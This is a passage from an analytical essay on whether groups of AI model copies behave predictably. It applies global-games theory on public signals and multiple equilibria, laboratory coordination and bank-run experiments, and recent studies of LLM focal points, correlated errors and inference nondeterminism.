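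There is less evidence of this kind for the strongest models. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested whether copies of a model correctly read a teammate in the card game Hanabi. All three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 were wrong together 1.66 times as often as expected from the model's accuracy and how hard the teammate was to read. Copies of two smaller models, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini, were not wrong together more often than expected.

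#### From errors to actions

Shared judgments matter for collective behavior only if they lead to shared actions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* looked at this by having 20 models rate job applicants for simulated firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. When 20 firms each used a different model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been a poor fit for the job, so the rejections were not necessarily all errors. But for someone forecasting how many applicants will be shut out, it makes no difference whether the models agree because they are right or because they are wrong.

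In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had seven models trade in 64 market scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, price volatility and analysts' views. For each model, the researchers estimated how its trades responded to the gap, subtracted that response, and compared what was left across models. They calculate that the variance of the average leftover trade cannot fall below 0.010, however many such models are combined, compared with 0.021 for a single model. The ratio of these figures implies an average correlation of just under one half between the models' leftover trades.

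More capable models had more similar leftovers, and it made no clear difference whether two models came from the same company. I treat the link with capability as tentative, because seven models form only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them. The size of the floor is also uncertain. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per scenario before comparing the models, which removes some of the individual variation, so the models look more alike than single agents would. They also note that the leftover trades may include sensible responses to the other facts in a scenario. If all seven models buy because an analyst is optimistic, an observer who has read the analyst's view can predict the purchases.

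Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market in which language-model agents traded alongside traders who placed random orders. When the agents had accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the asset's true value. In another version, every agent read commentary claiming that the value on its screen was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When these agents were the only traders besides the market maker, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders alone. The agents had often sold when the asset was priced below its true value. Anyone who had read the commentary had good reason to expect this, but an outside analyst who knew only the true value would have expected them to buy.

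## How public information brings back several equilibria

In that simulated market, anyone who knew what the agents had read could forecast them. The economists' worry about copies goes further. They argue that an observer may know everything the agents have read and still be unable to tell what they will do, because common information can support more than one equilibrium. The argument has four premises:

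1. Copies of a model draw on common information.
2. Common information works as a public signal.
3. A precise enough public signal restores multiplicity.
4. Multiplicity makes the outcome unpredictable.

It has been proved that a precise public signal brings back several equilibria. The proof also shows what properties a public signal must have, which helps in judging whether copies of an AI model have one.

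### One cutoff or three

Morris and Shin add a public signal to the investment game. All agents see y, a reading of θ whose error has standard deviation τ. Each agent also sees its own private signal x, whose error is independent of everyone else's and has standard deviation σ. The agent's best estimate of θ is then a weighted average of the two,

(σ²y + τ²x) / (σ² + τ²),

which leans towards whichever signal is more precise.

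Suppose agents invest if their estimate of θ is above a cutoff κ. Investing pays θ minus the share of the others who stay out, so an agent whose estimate is exactly κ is indifferent only if it expects a share κ of the others to stay out. Without a public signal, it would expect half of them to stay out whatever κ is, but with a public signal y, the share it expects depends on how κ compares with y. An agent whose estimate is above y attributes part of the difference to noise in its private signal, so it thinks most of the others have lower estimates.

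Morris and Shin work out the exact probability that another agent has a lower estimate, and the cutoff has to equal it:

κ = Φ(√γ(κ − y)), where γ = (σ²/τ⁴)(σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

As κ increases, the left side rises at a rate of 1. The right side rises at a rate of at most √(γ/2π), because the normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π). If γ is at most 2π (about 6.28), the right side never rises faster than the left, so the two sides are equal at only one value of κ, whatever y is. If γ is larger, the two sides are equal at three values of κ for some values of y.

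When y = 0.5, τ = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, γ is about 0.65 and the only cutoff is 0.5. If σ is 0.4 instead, γ is about 14.5 and there are three cutoffs, near 0.04, 0.5 and 0.96. The number of cutoffs changes from one to three when σ rises above about 0.28.

The outer two cutoffs lead to opposite results. With σ = 0.4, the public signal makes up 64 per cent of each agent's estimate. If the cutoff is 0.04, an agent stays out only if its private signal is below −0.78, and when θ is 0.5 fewer than one agent in a thousand has a signal that low. If the cutoff is 0.96, an agent invests only if its private signal is above 1.78, which is just as rare. So with the same θ, y and private signals, either practically everyone invests or practically no one does. The middle cutoff is unlikely to last. If the others raised theirs from 0.50 to 0.51, an agent's best reply would be a cutoff of about 0.513, so the crowd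 would move further from 0.50.

Even at σ = 0.4, there are several equilibria only when y is between about 0.42 and 0.58. When y is 0.7, the only cutoff is about 0.004, and nearly everyone invests. A precise public signal produces several equilibria when the news is ambiguous but only one when it is clearly good or bad.

### Overreaction with a single equilibrium

Public news can change collective behavior much more than its content justifies, even when γ is below 2π. With τ still at 0.3 and σ at 0.25, γ is about 4.9 and there is a single cutoff. If θ and y are both 0.5, half the agents invest. If y rises to 0.52 and θ stays the same, the cutoff falls to 0.37 and 82 per cent invest, because each agent knows that the others have seen the better news too, and that they know everyone else has seen it. If agents kept their cutoff at 0.5 and only updated their estimates, 52 per cent would invest.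 When σ is 0.1, the same change in y raises the share only to 55 per cent.

Morris and Shin measure this effect with what they call the publicity multiplier. They ask how far an agent's private signal would have to fall to cancel out a small rise in y and leave the agent indifferent again. They then divide the answer by what it would be if the agent cared only about θ and not about the others. At y = 0.5 the multiplier is about 6 when σ is 0.1 and about 19 when σ is 0.25, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 2π. (They also write that the multiplier is very small when private signals are very accurate. By their own formula, the cutoff then hardly moves, but the ratio is large, about 30 when σ is 0.01.)

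As indirect evidence, they cite the economist Michael Chwe, who found that advertisers pay more per viewer for very large audiences, such as the Super Bowl's, when they sell products that people want more if others have them too. Battery makers, whose customers do not care what others buy, do not pay extra.

Agents can overreact in this way even if public news barely changes their beliefs about θ. Suppose τ is 0.02 and σ is 0.001, so y makes up only 0.25% of each estimate. If y is 0.48, the cutoff is still about 0.55. When θ is 0.51, every agent knows this almost exactly, and none invests, although all would without the public signal. An agent with an estimate of 0.5 thinks another agent's estimate is slightly more likely to be below its own than above it, so it stays out. Agents with slightly higher estimates foresee this and stay out too, and so on up to 0.55.

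There is still only one equilibrium, so an outside analyst who had seen y could easily forecast this crowd's behavior, but one who knew only θ would get it completely wrong.

### Two ways of becoming alike

Agents can come to hold similar estimates either because their private signals are so poor that they all rely on the public signal, y, or because those signals are so accurate that they all know θ. The table shows both cases, with y = 0.5 and τ = 0.3 throughout.

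| Private error σ | Weight on y | Spread of the agents' estimates | γ | Cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 41% | 0.15 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 64% | 0.14 | 14.5 | 0.04, 0.5, 0.96 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 0.01 | about 10,000 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

The agents' estimates have the same tiny spread whether their private error is 0.01 or 9, but the accurate agents have one equilibrium and the ignorant agents have several for almost any y between 0 and 1. So we can't tell from how closely agents agree whether their game has several equilibria. It also matters what they agree on. The accurate agents' estimates are all close to θ, while the ignorant agents' are all close to y, which may be far from θ.

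As long as τ stays fixed, the accurate crowd has a single equilibrium until σ reaches exactly zero, as in the game without a public signal.

Several equilibria can return even when private signals improve along with public ones. *Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* (Hellwig, 2002) shows that the equilibria of the game with common knowledge return in the limit if the variance of the public signal shrinks at more than half the rate of the variance of the private ones. If private errors fall to a hundredth of their size, for example, public errors only have to fall to a little less than a tenth of theirs. The public signal can therefore restore several equilibria even as it becomes less and less precise compared with the private ones. In Morris and Shin's game, γ is about 8 when τ is 0.005 and σ is 0.0001, which is high enough for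 several equilibria even though the public signal is fifty times as noisy as a private one.

Hellwig traces this to common p-belief, a weaker form of common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. Common p-belief approaches common knowledge under the same condition on the variances.

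### Whether copies have a public signal

There is good evidence that copies draw on common information, or at least behave as if they do. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of one model play each other in simple games. When matching was rewarded, the copies tended to settle on the same focal point, an option that players choose because it stands out and they expect others to notice it too. They also tended to match when different choices would have been rewarded. The advantage was less reliable in larger teams, where the model DeepSeek-R1 14B did well in nearly every kind of game with two actions but in only one kind with three. The copies could have matched because they had the same information or because they reasoned about it in the same way, and the results of these games don't show which.

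Information that every copy has may not work as a public signal, because each copy also has to know that the others have it. In Morris and Shin's example, a conference call on market conditions with hundreds of participants moves markets more than separate calls that convey the same information, because everyone on it learns what the others have heard. If an operator gives a thousand copies the same report without telling them that the others have it too, each copy is like someone who got a separate call.

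Beliefs from training may be a better candidate for y. In Morris and Shin's model, y can also be the value of θ that all agents expect before they receive any private signal. Copies of a model start from the same expectation, and a copy that knows it is dealing with other copies can infer that they share it.

*A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (Kuhle, 2013) models agents who start with different beliefs and decide whether to attack a status quo, such as a currency peg, that falls if enough of them attack. The agents know how widely their starting beliefs differ. If the standard deviation of these beliefs is above 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, there is only one equilibrium, however precise the private signals are. This is because few agents are then close enough to the cutoff between attacking and not attacking for their choice to depend on what they expect the others to do.

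With τ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, a standard deviation of about 0.33 is enough in Kuhle's game. That is still a lot of disagreement, because coordination matters only in the range from 0 to 1. Copies given the same instructions have no disagreement, while models from different companies have some, but probably less than you would expect from the number of companies, because they often make the same mistakes.

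#### Shared errors that no agent can see

A model may also misread every document in the same direction, as in the earlier crowd with the shared error s. This makes the agents alike, but it does not give them a public signal, because no agent can see s or compare its own reading with it.

In fact, a shared error of this kind works against multiplicity. Write σₛ for the standard deviation of the shared error and σₑ for that of the individual error. Repeating Morris and Shin's calculation with both gives

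γ = (σₑ²/τ⁴)(τ² + σₛ² + σₑ²)/(2τ² + 2σₛ² + σₑ²).

The crowd with three cutoffs has a τ of 0.3 and a total private error of 0.4. If more of that error becomes shared while the total stays fixed, each agent's estimate of θ remains equally reliable. But once a little under half of the error variance is shared, γ falls below 2π and only one cutoff remains. When 91 per cent is shared, the figure Fortuna and Bertalanič measured for the typical model on their estimation questions, γ is about 0.9.

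This is because when an agent gets a surprisingly high signal, the cause is now probably a high θ or a high s, either of which would have raised the other agents' signals too. The agent therefore thinks the others' signals are about as likely to be above its own as below it, much as if there were no public signal.

Morris and Yildiz find a related effect after large shocks. They assume that the part of a shock that all agents share is far more likely to be extreme than the part specific to each agent. An agent hit by a very large shock then concludes that nearly all of it is shared, and again regards itself as typical. There may be several equilibria in normal times, but after such a shock each agent has only one reasonable action, the one that is best if the others are equally likely to choose either action.

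#### What agents believe about their rank

All these cases depend on an agent's rank belief, or how it thinks it compares with the others. *Common belief foundations of global games*, by Morris, Shin and Yildiz, shows more generally that only one action survives repeated elimination if the agents are all nearly certain that they have the same rank beliefs, nearly certain that the others are nearly certain of this, and so on at every level.

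*Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, a set of slides by Morris and Shin (2007) on the same work, illustrates rank beliefs with a student who knows only their own exam score. A high score could mean that the student did better than the rest or that the exam was easy. There is one equilibrium if the student's guess about their rank is the same whatever the score, but there may be several if a higher score makes the student more confident of being near the top. With the normal distributions in the investment game, any public signal creates some of this growing confidence, and γ measures how strong it is.

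The slides also mention the complaint that nobody knows what the "signals" in global games correspond to in real life, so arguments about whether σ or τ is larger can't be settled. Rank beliefs partly avoid this difficulty. One could even try to measure them in an AI agent, by showing a copy some material and asking how it thinks its reading compares with those of the other copies.

The proof in the slides assumes that no two agents tie. This is a serious restriction for copies of the same model, because copies that receive the same text may well arrive at exactly the same reading if their output has little randomness.

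#### When readings coincide

*Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) studies a game with the same payoffs as the investment game. Two depositors each learn only whether their bank looks good, middling or poor, so both can get the same report. A depositor stays if the bank looks good and runs if it looks poor, whatever the other does, so coordination is possible only after a middling report.

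Suppose a depositor with a middling report expects θ to be m. It thinks the other depositor also has a middling report with probability q, and otherwise is equally likely to have a good or a poor one. If both stay when their reports are middling, staying is worthwhile if m is at least (1 − q)/2. If both run when their reports are middling, running is worthwhile if m is at most (1 + q)/2. Both equilibria therefore exist for every m between these two values, which are 0.4 and 0.6 when q = 0.2, and 0.05 and 0.95 when q = 0.9. Here, making the reports more alike does produce multiple equilibria, even if the reports are all wrong in the same way.

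Correlation is a poor guide to when this happens. Suppose that a bank is middling, and that each of two depositors independently has an 80 per cent chance of getting a middling report, a 10 per cent chance of a good one and a 10 per cent chance of a poor one. If one depositor has a middling report, the other has a middling or poor one 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose that one depositor never gets a good report when the other gets a poor one, but each kind of report is as common as before. The correlation between their reports rises from 0 to 0.1. But when one depositor has a middling report, the other is now slightly more likely to have a good one, so the chance that the other has a middling or poor one falls from 90 per cent to just under 89. If a run was only just worth joining before, it no longer is. Basak and colleagues use an example like this to show that more correlated information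 can make the largest possible run smaller.

They propose a different measure of similarity. By this measure, information becomes more similar if an agent with any given signal thinks another agent is more likely to have the same signal and no more likely to have any particular different one. For a broad class of coordination games in which agents' payoffs depend on their own signals, they prove that the set of equilibria grows in every such game if and only if information becomes more similar in this way. They prove a comparable result for games like the bank run, where all payoffs depend on one common θ.

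Over time, correlation between signals can also work against common belief. In *Commonality of Information and Commonality of Beliefs*, Awaya and Krishna (2023) let agents repeatedly receive private signals about the same fact, and show that in the long run the agents' beliefs have more in common if the signals are independent than if they are correlated. A natural explanation is that an agent who gets an unusual run of independent signals can still trust that the others got ordinary ones and know the truth, whereas with correlated signals it has to suspect that the others were misled too.

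Whether common information gives copies several equilibria depends on what each copy can tell about the others' readings. Copies that know they all have one vendor's report and little else are close to the ignorant crowd in the table and could well have several equilibria. So could copies that sort what they read into a few broad grades and nearly always pick the same one. Copies that each read different documents and form finely graded estimates from them are more likely to have a single equilibrium, even if the model's training biases them all in the same direction. A single published figure may also do less to coordinate agents whose private information covers many separate matters. Morris and Shin (2005) argue in *Endogenous Public Signals and Coordination* that such a figure will not usually create anything close to common knowledge among them.

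### A model of AI investors

Danielsson and Uthemann apply this theory to a financial market in which some investors are AI systems and the rest are people. Each investor decides whether to run or stay. The fundamental θ is now the system's resilience, and a crisis occurs if the share of investors who run is at least θ. Running pays 0. Staying costs c, and returns b if there is no crisis.

When investors have only private signals, an investor at the cutoff regards every share of runners as equally likely, as in the investment game, and so puts the probability of avoiding a crisis at θ. Staying is then worth bθ − c on average, which is zero when θ is c/b. If staying costs 1 and returns 4, for example, a crisis occurs whenever θ is below 1/4. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to process information better than people and so to have more precise private signals. More precise signals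 leave the threshold at c/b, but fewer investors run needlessly when θ is above it, and almost all of them run when θ is below it.

Next they add a public signal. They argue that similarities between AI systems increase the signal's weight relative to private information and so make multiple equilibria more likely. They rely on Hellwig's result for this step and do not derive a condition for their own model. They represent the effect of AI as an increase in the ratio of the private error to the public one, σ/τ in the notation used here.

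The ratio σ/τ alone doesn't determine whether the game can have several equilibria. In the version with normal errors, as Kuhle restates it, the equilibrium is unique for every y only if σ²/τ⁴ is at most 2π. With σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, σ²/τ⁴ is 1.2. If AI cuts both errors to a third of those values, σ/τ doesn't change, but σ²/τ⁴ rises to 11.1 and several equilibria become possible. *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium* (Hellwig, 2000) makes the more general point that coordination on different outcomes is more likely when there is little noise overall and public information is relatively good. AI could therefore bring back several equilibria by making both public and private information more accurate, even if it didn't make people's sources more alike. Improving only the private signals would instead favor a unique equilibrium.

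The last part of the model concerns speed. AI investors who decide to run always get out in time, while people succeed only with probability p. If AI investors make up a share µ of the market, the threshold becomes

(c/b)[(1 − µ)p + µ].

With c/b at 1/4 and p at 0.6, a crisis occurs when the system's strength is below 0.15 if all investors are people, 0.20 if half are AI systems, and 0.25 if all are. Faster investors thus cause crises in a system that would otherwise have been strong enough to avoid them. But speed adds no new equilibria, so an observer who knows µ and p can still work out when a crisis will occur.

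Danielsson and Uthemann assume these properties of AI systems without measuring them. They support the assumption of better private signals with studies of machine learning for predicting financial crises, but add that the advantage may not extend to unprecedented crises. They give no estimate of σ or τ for systems that firms use. They also treat an AI system as a rational agent that maximises its payoff, so the model cannot show whether real language models would follow the equilibrium.

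Their warning that herd behavior becomes more likely as institutions' signals become more correlated also goes further than their model. In the model, the errors in investors' private signals are independent, and investors share only a public signal, which they all know they share. The model therefore applies to AI investors who watch the same data feed and know that they do, but not to investors whose shared AI model misleads them all in a way that none of them can see.

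## Whether several equilibria make the outcome hard to forecast

Even if a group of copies does have a precise public signal, and its game therefore has several equilibria, the economists' argument still needs its fourth premise, that nobody can then tell which equilibrium will occur. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), which simulates depositors with language models, makes this point about the classic theory of bank runs. An analyst who knows only that the theory allows several equilibria cannot tell when or how depositors will end up in one of them.

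But having several equilibria only means that payoffs and information do not settle the outcome. Habit may settle it instead, as with the agents in the earlier example who keep investing because they always have. In other cases, one option stands out to everybody, or everybody reacts to the same sunspot, a public signal unrelated to payoffs.

### An attack on a currency

For *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels had students play a game modelled on a speculative attack. In such an attack, traders sell a currency to force a devaluation, and they succeed only if enough of them sell. Their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the experiment in detail.

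The experiment had 25 sessions with 15 people each. In every round, each person made ten choices between a safe option, which paid a fixed amount, and attacking, which paid Y points if enough of the group attacked and nothing otherwise. A computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90. A higher Y raised the payoff from a successful attack and lowered the number of attackers needed. In most sessions that number was (80 − Y)/4, which is ten people at Y = 40 and five at Y = 60.

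In 13 sessions everyone saw Y. In the other 12, each person saw only a private signal within 10 points of Y. When the safe option paid 20 and everyone saw Y, the game had two equilibria at every Y between 20 and 76, one in which everybody attacks and one in which nobody does. With private signals it had only one equilibrium, in which people attack on signals above about 42. On average, enough people then attack for the attack to succeed when Y is above about 44.

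Having several equilibria did not make the groups that saw Y much harder to forecast. People used cutoffs in both kinds of session. About 92 per cent of the time, a person's ten choices fitted a rule of playing safe below some number and attacking above it. Each group's cutoff also stayed much the same from round to round. Every group played with two safe payments, which gives 26 cases in which everyone saw Y. In 24 of them, a single value of Y separated all the failed attacks from all the successful ones, compared with 9 of 24 cases with private signals.

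The table shows where different observers could have placed the point at which attacks start to succeed. It covers groups new to the game, in the sessions just described, with a safe payment of 20.

| What the observer knows | Everyone saw Y | Private signals |
|---|---|---|
| Only the payoffs and the kind of information | anywhere from 20 to 76 | about 44 |
| Where other groups switched | 33 to 48 | 38 to 50 |
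| This group's own earlier rounds | a range 3.6 points wide | a range 4.4 points wide |

Having several equilibria is a serious problem for the observer in the first row but hardly matters to the record-keeper in the last row, who did slightly better when there were several. Across all versions of the game, the range in which a group's attacks might either fail or succeed was 2.6 points wide when everyone saw Y and 3.7 points wide with private signals. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the published article concludes that the two kinds of group were about equally predictable. Private signals also add uncertainty because their errors are random, so the same Y can lead to success one time and failure the next.

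A single equilibrium did not guarantee a good forecast either. For the groups with private signals, the theory was almost exactly right when the safe option paid 20. When it paid 50, the theory predicted that attacks would start to succeed at a Y of about 62, but on average they started to succeed at about 55. For the groups that saw Y, a rule of thumb worked better than any of the standard theories. If each person thinks that every other person will attack with probability 2/3, they should switch to attacking at a Y of 40 when the safe option pays 20 and at 52 when it pays 50. The observed averages were 40 and 53. But Heinemann and colleagues chose 2/3 to fit these same data, so the close match is not an independent test of the rule.

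A group's history mattered too. With a safe payment of 20, groups that had already played with a payment of 50 switched about 5 points lower than groups that were just starting. The working paper suggests that members of the experienced groups had seen their group coordinate well and trusted it to do so again.

Such habits take time to form. When everyone saw Y, people made fewer and fewer choices they had reason to regret, until the safe payment changed and the group had to find a new cutoff. A bank run may be the first its depositors have faced, in which case there is no record to consult.

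### Events that matter only because people react to them

A group can also make a habit of following a sunspot, such as the coin toss in the earlier example. *Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Fisher, 2005) gave the first direct evidence that people do this. People followed a sunspot only if they shared an understanding of what it meant. The effect also depended on what else they could see. Sunspots always affected a market in which traders could not see each other's orders, but only occasionally affected one in which they could.

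In *Do Sunspots Matter?*, Arifovic and Jiang (2014) had groups of ten play a bank-run game. In each round, everyone saw an announcement that forecast either many withdrawals or few. The participants knew that a computer had generated the announcements at random. But in six practice rounds, the experimenters had fixed the withdrawals so that the announcements came true, which gave participants some reason to expect others to follow the announcements.

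The game had three versions, which differed in how many depositors had to stay for staying to pay more than withdrawing. A run and calm were both equilibria in all three. When only 20 per cent had to stay, almost nobody withdrew, whatever the announcement. When 90 per cent had to stay, more than 80 per cent withdrew on average after either announcement. An observer could have forecast both results fairly well from the payoffs alone.

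Only the middle version, in which 70 per cent had to stay, left the outcome open. Four of its six groups followed the announcements through all 50 rounds. These groups averaged 0.4 to 2.1 withdrawals after a forecast of few, and 7.8 to 8.5 after a forecast of many. The other two groups started in the same way but later ran regardless of the announcement.

Anyone who saw the announcements could easily forecast the four groups that followed them. Someone who missed the announcements could do no better, on average, than guess about five withdrawals, and would usually be off by three or more. If they had kept a record of earlier rounds, though, they could still do fairly well by expecting the last round to repeat, because the same announcement came up again four times out of five.

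In the laboratory, everyone knows which event might serve as the sunspot, but elsewhere an observer has to find it among everything the group sees. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* points out that sunspots do little to explain modern runs, since they are by definition unexpected. Duffy and Fisher's result narrows the search a little, because if people must agree on what the event means, a headline that predicts withdrawals is a better candidate than the weather.

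Random messages, known as sunspots, can make behavior harder to forecast even when a game has only one equilibrium. In *Sunspots in Global Games* (Heinemann and Moradi, 2018), people in groups of eight could pay a small fee to read a message that said "Choose A" or "Choose B" at random. Some groups saw the fundamental exactly, while others had private signals precise enough to leave only one equilibrium, in which nobody buys the message. Yet in about a third of the 22 groups, including some with private signals, there was a stage at which people with middling signals were more likely to buy and follow the message than to do anything else. People also thought that about twice as many others were following the message as actually were.

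### What stands out to copies

Copies of a language model have no shared habits to follow unless they can see what happened before, but the same option may stand out to them. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 models and 301 people. Players answered twelve open-ended requests, such as to name a city, a color or a positive number. One version of the instructions required only a valid answer. Another offered a reward for giving the same answer as a second player, and a third for giving a different one. People played only with people, and models only with models. Each model answered every request 50 times in each version, with no memory of its other answers. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

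| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the other player | 3.5% | 27% | 9% |

The matching game has as many equilibria as there are valid answers, all with the same payoff. Nobody could predict from the payoffs alone which city the copies would name, but anyone who knew the model's most common answer would usually be right. If that answer has a share p of the model's answers, two copies agree with a probability between p² and p. An agreement rate of 72 per cent therefore means that the most common answer accounts for between 72 and 85 per cent of answers on average. For people, the corresponding range is 31 to 56 per cent. A large crowd of copies would be even easier to forecast than a single copy, because random differences between their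 answers largely cancel out, as in the earlier crowd with individual errors.

The most common answer depends on the task, however. The number 1 made up only 5.8 per cent of the models' answers when any positive number would do, but 79 per cent when the models had to match. The letter "e" went from being the fifth most common answer to making up about half of all answers. A tester who had only asked for a number or a letter would have forecast the matching game wrongly.

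Copies seem to agree mostly without reasoning about each other as copies. The main experiment described the other player only as "another LLM". When Ballestero and colleagues changed this to an identical copy, agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the matching task and fell by 2.0 percentage points in the differing task, and either change could be due to chance. However, models that do not write out their reasoning before answering did get significantly better at differing. Copies also agreed 58 per cent of the time when they had no reason to. So copies can reach the same equilibrium without anything like common knowledge, just because each gives the answer it would have given anyway.

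Trying to match can even make a model's answers match less often. Claude Sonnet 4's answers matched each other 89 per cent of the time when any answer would do, but only 79 per cent when the task was to match. The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier, and results varied considerably between them, so the averages may not apply to current models.

### Finding out what the focal point is

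People who forecast a model's choice from their own sense of the obvious answer may get it wrong. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. When the task was to match answers, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. There, the models tended to choose options that were central in some way, while people drew on a wider range of cues, including cultural ones.

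The models also relied on the order of the options. When GPT-oss-120B reasoned at greater length, it often produced an elaborate argument and then fell back on a rule such as choosing the first option in the list. The researchers had shuffled the lists, so the order worked much like a sunspot, an irrelevant signal that can still coordinate choices. An observer has to know the order in which the copies will see the options to forecast what they will choose. If the copies see different orders, their choices may not match at all.

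A small change in the instructions can also have a large effect. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models coordinated at least as well as people on both sets of questions. Telling them to choose what was most salient to humans made little difference.

Some tasks require agents to share a whole convention rather than a single answer, and there may be no focal point for them to agree on. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a game in which one agent gives hints about a target and another has to guess it. In one case, an agent's convention was internally consistent but so arbitrary that another agent was unlikely to think of it independently, and coordination failed.

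An analyst can thus base a forecast on a focal point instead of a unique equilibrium. A unique equilibrium can be calculated from the payoffs and the agents' information, but finding a focal point requires asking the model the question in the form the copies will receive it, or looking at what copies did in similar cases.

### When copies need to make different choices

In some tasks, agents do better by making different choices. For example, two delivery robots should not both go to the same house. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of the same model were much worse at this than people, even though the copies could produce enough alternatives. When each model first listed up to 100 valid answers and then picked one at random, two copies agreed only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent when they were trying to differ.

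There is also a mathematical limit on how well copies can do. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, consider N agents that each choose one of K targets independently and with the same probabilities, as copies with identical inputs would. The chance that they all choose different targets is at most

(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K),

which they reach by choosing uniformly at random. This is 1/2 for two copies and two targets, and less than 4 per cent for five copies and five targets. The chance that they all choose the same target, by contrast, can be as high as 1.

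In one experiment, two copies of the same model had ten steps to collect eight balls, and a copy could take a ball only if the other did not reach for it at the same time. At temperature zero, the copies never finished. They reached for the same ball, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again. Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help, because the titles did not determine which balls each should take.

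Yuan and colleagues then told each agent to work out from the scene how the team should divide the work, and to take the part that matched its title. Across all their ball-collecting and similar tasks, including some that required the agents to choose the same target, agents given these instructions succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.1 per cent for agents told to predict each other's choices.

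Being alike hurt the performance of the copies that kept colliding, but it made them easy to forecast. Their task has many equilibria, one for each way of dividing the balls, and the copies reached none of them. A forecaster who knew the model, its temperature and its instructions could have predicted the collisions, while one who had studied only the equilibria would have wrongly expected the copies to divide the balls.

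Randomness makes each copy's choice harder to forecast, but not necessarily the group's overall behavior. If many copies each choose between two roads with equal probability, about half will take each road, even though nobody can predict which one a particular copy will take.

Copies that keep learning can get stuck in this kind of pattern. In *The Symmetry Trap*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues study symmetric games that reward players for choosing differently from each other. They prove that learners who start out identical end up choosing at random with the same probabilities, even where they would do better to take different roles. A large enough difference between the learners lets them escape. Who then takes which role may depend on details of that difference, which an outside analyst is unlikely to know.

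Copies of the strongest models may be better at taking different roles. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* scored pairs of copies on a scale from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, where 0 is what they would earn in the worst equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy. In games that reward choosing different actions, several small open models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Copies that choose at random with the same probabilities could hardly score that high, so Luna's copies probably used some difference between their inputs, such as which of them was Player 1. An observer who knew which difference they used could forecast which copy would do what.

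### Matching words and choosing under risk

Naming the same city is a different task from deciding whether to leave a fund. Players earn the same amount whichever city they both name, so they have no reason to avoid the one that stands out. In the investment game, an agent may think that investing is the obvious choice for the group and still stay out, because it would lose money if too few others invested.

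The agents may also have to agree on a point along a continuous scale, where no choice is as obvious as Paris. The groups in Heinemann and colleagues' experiment often managed this. In at least 18 of the 26 cases in which everyone saw Y, the researchers had the impression that the group had settled on a value at which the number of attackers needed falls by one. But those groups had eight rounds to find it, and after each round they saw how many people had attacked.

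The closest evidence in these studies on copies of a model comes from the stag hunt, a game in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. Both players do best if both take a risky action, but each can guarantee a smaller payoff by playing safe. GPT-5.6 Luna again scored at least 0.86, and two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9. So copies can settle on the better equilibrium even when it is risky. But each copy had only one partner, knew the exact payoffs, and knew that the partner ran the same model. In the mutual fund that Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated, a larger and less certain setting, the copies found no focal point.

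## Forecasting a group of copies by running one of them

Someone who has the model can run a copy on the inputs that the agents will receive and record what it does, without working out which option will stand out to the copies. This also accounts for the shared error s, which the outside analyst could not know. A copy that reads the same documents makes the same mistake, so the insider doesn't have to measure s.

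The method rests on four assumptions:

1. Copies with the same weights and the same input take the same action.
2. The observer has the weights, or can query the model, and knows the inputs.
3. The model acts in the trial as it will in earnest.
4. The forecast does not change what it forecasts.

Identical actions are rare in practice, but a forecaster can usually manage without them. The other assumptions cause more trouble.

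### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next piece of text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times. All the answers were identical up to the words that introduce Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

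The variation starts with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model does a vast number of additions for each piece of text, and doing them in a different order can slightly change its probabilities. When two continuations are almost equally likely, that is enough to change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

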